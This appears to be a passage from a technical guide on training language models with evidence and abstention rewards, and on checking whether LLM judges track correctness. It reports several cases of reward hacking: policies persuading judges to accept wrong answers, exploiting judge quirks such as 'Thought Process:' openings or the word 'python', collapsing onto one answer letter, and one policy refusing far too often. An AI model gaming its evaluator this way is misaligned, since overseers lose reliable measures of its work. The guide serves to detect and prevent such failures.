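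The evidence reward helps most at the start. Once the policy lists each of the four chunks 80% of the time, the answer reward alone gives a push of 0.08, twice that of the evidence reward.

The assumption behind the proof is questionable because the policy still has the whole document when it writes its answer, so it may list the wrong chunks and still answer correctly. The answer reward would then do little to improve the list, even if the policy were learning to read well. The proof explains why the listing can fail to improve, but only an experiment can show whether the answers suffer too.

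### What the extra reward pays for

A reward for every needed chunk would encourage the policy to list the entire document. Chen and colleagues therefore use an F-score, F, which combines recall (the share of needed chunks in the list) with precision (the share of listed chunks that are needed) and gives recall more weight. If a question needs four chunks, a list with two of them and one irrelevant chunk has an F-score of 0.53, while a list of all 64 chunks scores 0.25. The total reward is

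r + 0.1F + 0.9rF

where r is the answer reward. With r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a perfect list earns 0.1 with a wrong answer and 2 with a right one.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and code, with documents of up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows results for the largest, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on three tests of long-document question answering.

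| Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| **Imitating reference answers** | 72.23 | 39.6 | 71.16 |
| **Answer reward only** | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| **Answer and evidence rewards** | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

Training with the answer reward alone left the model slightly worse than no training. Adding the evidence reward raised its score from 73.17 to 88.90 on RULER-QA and from 39.8 to 46.5 on LongBench v2. The answer reward alone did help an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising its RULER-QA score from 62.8 to 67.8, but adding the evidence reward raised it to 80.3. These gains address part of the objection to the proof, since the tests score answers rather than lists of chunks.

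Neither the answer reward nor the evidence reward was enough alone. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy rewarded only for its answers soon stopped getting better at finding the needed chunks. The policy rewarded only for finding evidence improved quickly on LongBench v2 but later declined, because nothing rewarded it for using the evidence correctly. Performance was best when 10% of the evidence reward didn't depend on the answer.

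### Who labels the evidence?

This reward requires a list of the chunks needed to answer each question. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model write the questions, answers and lists and then grade them, and they kept only examples rated at least 9 out of 10. Training on the best-rated candidates instead of the worst-rated ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench v2 from 34.8 to 38.6.

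Even a published example has a doubtful label. The question is why the Mehrikans, a people in J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, died out despite winning a naval war. The label lists four chunks, but the accompanying explanation needs only three. The fourth mentions climate changes that another chunk describes in more detail. A policy that left it out would have an F-score of 0.79 instead of 1, even though it had found everything it needed.

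Guan and colleagues avoid these labels by having a reward model rate the usefulness of the policy's quotations. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 58.0% across eight benchmarks before training, 59.2% after training on answers alone and 63.1% with the evidence reward. When they raised the evidence reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the average fell to 59.2%. They still needed an answer key to compute the answer reward and to keep retraining the reward model on cases where its ratings agreed with the answers' correctness.

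Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, object to fixed chunks because the cuts can split information that belongs together. Their policy quotes the document as it reasons, and a small fixed model measures how much easier each quotation is to predict with the document and question than without them. The reward for a quotation s is

1 − L(s | question, document) / L(s)

where L is the average surprise per token. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% on LongBench v2, compared with 32.8% for answer-only training. But almost any exact quotation is easier to predict with the document in view, relevant or not, so the reward may do more to encourage genuine quotations than useful ones.

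### When an answer-only reward was enough

Molfese, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) obtained their best results on familiar tasks by rewarding answers alone. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval and Efficient KV-Caching*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about collections of short Wikipedia passages, where a few passages were relevant and the rest were distractors on similar topics. They compared five rewards on question sets of the same kind and on unfamiliar tasks, including questions about novels and financial reports.

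| Reward | Similar questions | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 69.6 | 43.0 |
| **Answer only** | 80.3 | 45.2 |
| **Answer and exact list of passages** | 77.2 | 43.6 |
| **Answer, exact list and quotes** | 72.9 | 43.1 |
| **Answer, exact list and full passages** | 70.2 | 42.2 |
| **Answer and judged reasoning** | 78.6 | 45.3 |

The two studies rewarded evidence differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict LongRLVR. Molfese and colleagues rewarded a list only if it exactly matched the relevant passages, and each question had about four of these on average. Like the answer reward, this gives the policy nothing for finding three of the four. The answers may also have been easier to find among short passages than in a book. In both studies, answer-only training slightly lowered the LongBench v2 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

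The judge in the last row received the relevant passages rather than the whole collection, along with the correct answer and the policy's reasoning. It scored the reasoning, its use of the passages and the answer. This reward transferred best to questions about financial reports, where the score rose from 49.9 to 58.8, but it hardly changed the LongBench v2 score (32.0 to 32.6). Answer-only training raised the score on open questions about novels from 30.0 to 38.2 and slightly lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about them.

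Some of the gain on similar questions can't come from finding the relevant passages. On HotpotQA, the trained policy scored 81.1, while the untrained model scored 72.2 even when Molfese and colleagues told it which passages were relevant. The policy may have learned to ignore distractions or to answer in the expected form. It could also earn some reward from memory, since the untrained model answered 27% of the HotpotQA questions and 56% of those in another set, TriviaQA, without any passages.

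### When the evidence doesn't fit

An evidence reward can't help if the policy never sees the deciding evidence, as with most of the truncated QuALITY stories. A developer can drop the affected questions, retrieve the missing evidence, give the policy a longer input, or reward it for abstaining.

Dropping questions is the simplest option. Molfese and colleagues kept only those whose passages fitted within 32,000 tokens. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) filters data from LongRLVR more strictly. Its training set includes only documents of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and questions that need two to five chunks, and it excludes questions that can be answered from a single piece of evidence.

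A filter should remove questions that can't be answered from the policy's input, but not those that are merely hard. When Chen and colleagues removed hard questions, the LongBench v2 score fell from 38.6 to 35.8, almost as low as with no filtering. A developer can't tell the two kinds apart from the policy's failure rate. They could instead give a much stronger model exactly the same input and drop the question if that model fails but succeeds with the full text.

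Retrieval keeps more questions answerable. Molfese and colleagues' untrained model answered 78.6% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly with 32,000 tokens of retrieved text, compared with 72.0% when it had the whole book. With only 4,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. During training, a developer with labelled evidence can also insert a needed passage that the search missed, but this isn't possible once people use the model on their own documents.

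A longer input avoids the search but takes more compute. Training documents can be shorter than those the policy will eventually read. Molfese and colleagues trained on at most 32,000 tokens, yet accuracy on HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens rose from 52.3% to 74.3%. Yu, Chen and colleagues started with documents of up to 16,000 tokens and then doubled the limit.

### Paying a policy to abstain

Some documents don't contain the answer, so a policy should learn to abstain even if its input is never truncated. Using a larger model may not help. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), larger models were no better at abstaining, and questions without enough evidence remained difficult.

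The simplest reward gives a fixed amount b for abstaining, r for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A policy that is right with probability p then earns more on average by answering only if pr is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on school mathematics with a small model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. Every problem was solvable, so abstaining was never the best response, but it always earned a reward. Across this task, logic puzzles and bug-finding, no model stopped trying when an attempt initially earned more on average than the safe response. When an attempt earned less, models usually gave up, although some improved fast enough to recover if the reward for the safe response was only slightly too high.

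On two-option questions about a document, a reward of 0.7 for abstaining would work for a policy that is right 90% of the time with the evidence and 50% without it. But if the policy is right only 60% of the time with the evidence, as it may be early in training, it earns more by abstaining on every question, so it gets no practice at finding evidence. Rewarding abstention only when the evidence is missing solves this problem, because the policy must attempt the other questions to earn any reward from them.

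*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward. The researchers made sure that the retrieved passages included the needed evidence in half of the training examples, and replaced that evidence with distractors in the other half. The policy had to quote its evidence and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient. Correctly declaring it insufficient earned a fixed reward, and a lucky guess from memory added nothing to the reward. The table compares policies built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

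| Training | QASPER: right when evidence is present | QASPER: abstains when it is missing | HotpotQA: right when evidence is present | HotpotQA: abstains when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| **ARENA** | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| **TrustAlign** | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| **GRACE** | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA's reward doesn't account for missing evidence, and its policy learned to invent answers. TrustAlign, which trains on preferences for well-supported answers, produced a policy that refused far too often. GRACE had the best balance between answering and abstaining with Qwen3, but a Llama model trained the same way abstained on only 44.6% of the HotpotQA questions that lacked evidence, down from 89.2% before training. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

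### Why the judge must know what the policy saw

A judge with the full document can still reward abstention unfairly. Suppose the scene that answers the question comes at the end of a story, but the policy's input stops halfway. The judge finds the answer and penalizes the policy for abstaining, so the policy learns to guess. If the judge instead relies on a search that missed a scene the policy had read, it makes the opposite mistake and rewards the policy for abstaining on a question the policy could have answered.

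The judge therefore needs either the policy's exact input or a label recording whether that input contains the evidence. With the label, the judge doesn't have to read the document. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), GPT-4o sees only the end of the policy's final answer and classifies it as right, wrong or an abstention. The question's label then determines whether an abstention earns a reward or a penalty. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for explaining what information is missing, which makes blanket refusal less rewarding.

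These labels can be wrong if evidence remains elsewhere. When Molfese and colleagues checked the distractors for their Wikipedia questions, they found an average of about four relevant passages per question, up from two. Removing only the originally labelled passages could therefore leave a question answerable and teach the policy to ignore good evidence. Removing every passage on the topic, as Franzone and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

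A developer without labels can use the policy's own record to estimate when it should abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and it lowers the reward for abstaining as the model's earlier success rate on that question rises. The reward falls further if the model abstains too often overall. Answering earns a higher reward on average once the success rate exceeds one half. This suits open-ended questions, where blind guesses seldom succeed. On two-option questions, a policy without the evidence already succeeds half the time, so the reward gives it little incentive to abstain. A low success rate may also mean that the evidence is present but hard to find, and the reward would then encourage the policy to abstain on the questions from which it could learn most.

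## How can a developer check that the reward tracks correctness?

Training runs normally and the reward can rise even when text is missing from what the reward model sees, so a developer has to look for the fault deliberately, starting with the model's inputs.

### What reaches each model?

The developer should first print complete inputs for the policy and the judge, exactly as each model receives them. The printed text should be decoded from the tokens after the code has applied its length limit, because the data file may contain a whole story when the model receives only part of it. To count truncated documents, the developer can add an unusual string to the end of each one and count the inputs that are missing it. Chandna and colleagues did this with the programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study.

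The inputs may also contain text that should be absent. If a judge can read the answer key, it will look better than it is. In Zhou's programming experiment, an automated check confirmed that no judge's prompt contained the unit-test results.

The next step is to estimate how many questions the policy's input can settle. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge this with the full story in view, but separate calls give a cleaner estimate. A strong model answers every question from the policy's exact input, and then again from the question and options alone. If its accuracy is a with the input and b without it, the share of questions that the input settles is roughly

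(a − b) / (1 − b)

With 65% and 60%, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.40, or about 12%. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever the evidence is there, so the developer should confirm that the model does well with the full document. The same calculation works for the judge's input.

### The document-swap test

A judge may score answers without using the document it is given. To check for this, the developer can score the same answers with the right document, with no document, and with a document of similar length from another question.

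Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran this test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using answers that language models had written from retrieved passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the errors that human annotators had marked.

| Source given to the judge | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The right one** | 92.3% | 7.5 |
| **None** | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| **Another item's** | 76.1% | 20.9 |

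The judge found more errors when given the wrong source than when given no source, but only because it flagged more of everything, correct and incorrect content alike. A developer who counted only the errors found might conclude that any document helps.

Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on 1,100 claims with human labels. The judges' discrimination, calculated from their balanced accuracies, was 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. But on summaries of long documents, supplying the document raised one judge's discrimination only from 0.38 to 0.40. If scores change this little, the judge is making little use of the text.

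A large change in the judge's scores when a wrong document replaces the right one is weaker evidence that the judge checks answers properly. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. In one test with eight solutions per problem, average accuracy was 35.2% when the reward model was given the right problem, 32.2% when it was given no problem and 24.0% when it was given a different one. Without any selection, accuracy was 24.8%. A mismatched problem therefore removed the benefit of selection, but the reward model kept about 70% of that benefit with no problem at all. A judge of answers about stories could likewise detect that the names in an answer don't appear in the document, without checking the evidence that decides whether the answer is correct.

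A stricter test changes only the fact that decides the answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited the technical standard in force on a given date. A correct citation becomes wrong if the date is moved past the standard's replacement. In an early trial, one model flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever the date. Shah and colleagues also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

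For a story, the developer could write a version in which Russell does fear losing his mind. The judge's verdict on that answer should then change from wrong to right. The developer would have to change every passage that bears on the answer, which may be impractical for questions that draw on a third of the story.

The developer should run these tests with everything the judge will receive in training. Shah and colleagues gave their judges both the old and new standards, and sometimes a record of replacements with half the entries missing. On 24 errors not covered by the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone but only 1 when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and 9 with it. A summary or a set of search results might similarly distract a judge from a story. If the judge receives a reference answer, the developer can swap that as well, as Lee and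 colleagues did.

### Testing the judge on the policy's own answers

A judge's discrimination depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges scored two models' answers to the same biology questions. One judge's discrimination was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3. The other judge's figures were 0.38 and 0.09, and the lower one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions.

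The developer therefore needs a sample of answers, scored against the answer key, from the policy that is about to be trained. The sample can't be tiny, because with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a measured discrimination of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12.

The developer can then test the judge by using it to select answers, which takes less compute than training. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the developer keeps one that the judge accepts. In Zhou's programming experiment, the weakest judge overstated success by 20 percentage points with a single program and by 59 points after selection, while true success rose only from 27% to 29%. If the gap widens like this, the developer has reason to fix the judge before training.

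A rehearsal can't reveal tricks that the policy hasn't discovered yet, so testing the judge on deliberately bad answers, such as an empty one or one with an invented quotation, is also worthwhile. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a policy that came to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because its judge tended to accept such openings.

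### What to record during training

The most important measurement is the policy's accuracy against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training process can use. Gupta and Joshi recommend plotting this accuracy beside the reward and measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. The accuracy test should include documents that the policy hasn't trained on, to rule out memorized answers.

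The judge's initial error rate is a poor measure of whether the reward tracks correctness, because the damage depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model's score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

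A rising false-positive rate is the clearest sign that the policy is learning to persuade the judge that wrong answers are correct. The developer can also record how often the policy picks each answer letter, which takes little effort and would have revealed the collapse onto one letter in the QuALITY runs. Accuracy should be reported separately for each correct letter, because a policy can favor one letter without this being visible in its overall accuracy.

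If the policy quotes the document, a program can count the quotations that don't match the text. If the count rises during training, that suggests the judge is rewarding made-up quotations. A falling count is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that answers are improving, because a wrong answer can still quote the document accurately.

Longer outputs can be another warning sign. In Zhou's three Gemma runs with inflated acceptance, the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the two runs without inflation, it ended at 12% and 23%. But outputs can also grow longer for good reasons, as they did in the next experiment when the reward came from the answer key.

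### A random-reward floor and an answer-key ceiling

Two control runs that differ from the main run only in the reward help a developer interpret a change in accuracy. The first replaces the judge's score with a coin flip, which shows how much accuracy changes when the reward contains no information about correctness. The second rewards answers that match the answer key, which shows how much the policy can learn when the verdict on each answer is perfect.

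Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used both controls while training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the reference answer. They had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers by other models, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8, for example, would be right.

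| Reward | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| **No training** | 72.2% |
| **Random** | 72.8% |
| **Ordinary judge of the same size** | 75.5% |
| **Calibrated judge** | 76.8% |
| **Answer key** | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge's reward was about as useful as the answer key. The random reward added only 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so the reward itself caused most of the improvement. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition once, and the difference between the two judges is too small to support a conclusion. Throughout training, they also compared scores with the actual correctness of the policy's own answers. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking.

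The judge did less well on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, although only 17% were. At an acceptance threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers. Training with the judge brought held-out accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, a difference that could be noise. They did no random-reward run on these problems, so it is unclear how much of the 1.9-point gain over the policy before training came from the judge.

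A developer should therefore check calibration separately on hard questions, because good average calibration can hide overconfidence on them. Long documents also need a separate check, because this judge accepts at most 8,192 tokens and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claims about long inputs.

The floor can be well above zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to the model's memory of the test problems, and finds that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a new test. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. A model may also have memorized QuALITY's public stories, which is another reason to test on unfamiliar documents.

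Feedback can also be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its responses using reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model revised without a report, the share rose to 87%.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 1,000 two-option questions before and after training, and the developer compares the judge's verdicts with a hidden answer key.

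| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 520 | 530 |
| **Right answers accepted** | 338 | 477 |
| **Wrong answers** | 480 | 470 |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 288 | 418 |
| **Accuracy** | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| **Acceptance rate** | 62.6% | 89.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| **Discrimination** | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Before training, the judge accepts 626 of the 1,000 answers: 338 of the 520 right ones (65%) and 288 of the 480 wrong ones (a false-positive rate of 60%). Its discrimination is therefore 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. With this many questions, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the judge may be no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

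Training raised the judge's acceptance rate by 27 points but accuracy by only one point, which is within the noise. The policy learned very little beyond how to get its answers accepted. The judge now accepts nearly nine in ten answers, whether they are correct or incorrect.

These counts can't show whether the policy had the document, so the developer needs the answer-key control to find out. The next table compares this run with three other invented runs. It assumes that a judge without the text can't check quotations.

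| Who lacks the text | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | False-positive rate | Discrimination | Final accuracy in answer-key control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 52% → 72% | 52% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0.80 → 0.77 | 75% |
| **Judge** | 52% → 53% | 63% → 90% | 60% → 89% | 0.05 → 0.01 | 74% |
| **Policy** | 52% → 53% | 52% → 53% | 10% → 12% | 0.80 → 0.78 | 54% |
| **Both** | 52% → 52% | 63% → 89% | 60% → 89% | 0.05 → 0.00 | 54% |

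If only the policy lacks the text, the acceptance rate stops rising along with accuracy, so the developer can see that something is wrong without an answer key. If the judge lacks the text, the reward curve looks like that of a successful run. The results are almost identical whether only the judge lacks the text or both do, except in the last column, where the answer key helps only the policy that has the text.

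The control can mislead. A policy may improve without the text by learning clues in the options, or fail to improve with the text because it can't find the evidence. The printed inputs and the estimate of how many questions can be answered from them help distinguish these cases.

### When there is no answer key

Most documents that users supply have no answer key, but the developer can have people check a random sample of the policy's answers against the full documents, with no time limit. Zhou's results with model judges suggest that these people should write down their own answer to each question before they see the policy's. They also shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which checkpoint wrote the answer.

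Reading 200 stories of QuALITY's average length takes one person more than 50 hours. Asking several questions about each story reduces the reading, but the answers are then less independent, so the sample provides less information than the same number of questions about separate stories.

If accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points when readers check 100 answers, 7 when they check 200 and 3 when they check 1,000. Two separate samples of 200 are therefore enough to detect a rise from 50% to 72%, but not a rise of four points. Checking the same questions at both checkpoints usually narrows the margin of error on the change. Readers also make mistakes, and if they misjudge 7% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, a true accuracy of 72% will appear as 69%.

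The audit also gives the judge's error rates, which the developer can use to correct its acceptance rate on a much larger set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / discrimination

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 30% of answers overall. About 200 labels are then enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually easy because these rates imply an accuracy of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. At 50% accuracy, the same judge and 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide, while the labels alone would give one 14 points wide.

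The correction is useless for a judge that can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. At the end of the invented run, the formula correctly gives 53%. But if the audit had estimated the false-positive rate one percentage point lower, the formula would have given 76%.

The developer also needs fresh labels for each checkpoint, because the judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a case where a judge agreed closely with human labels overall, but its scores showed no difference between two versions of a system. The judge's length bias affected the versions differently, and correcting for it with a random sample of good human labels showed that one version was better. In Fiedler's biology test, reusing one model's error rates for another produced a confident estimate that the better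 model was worse.
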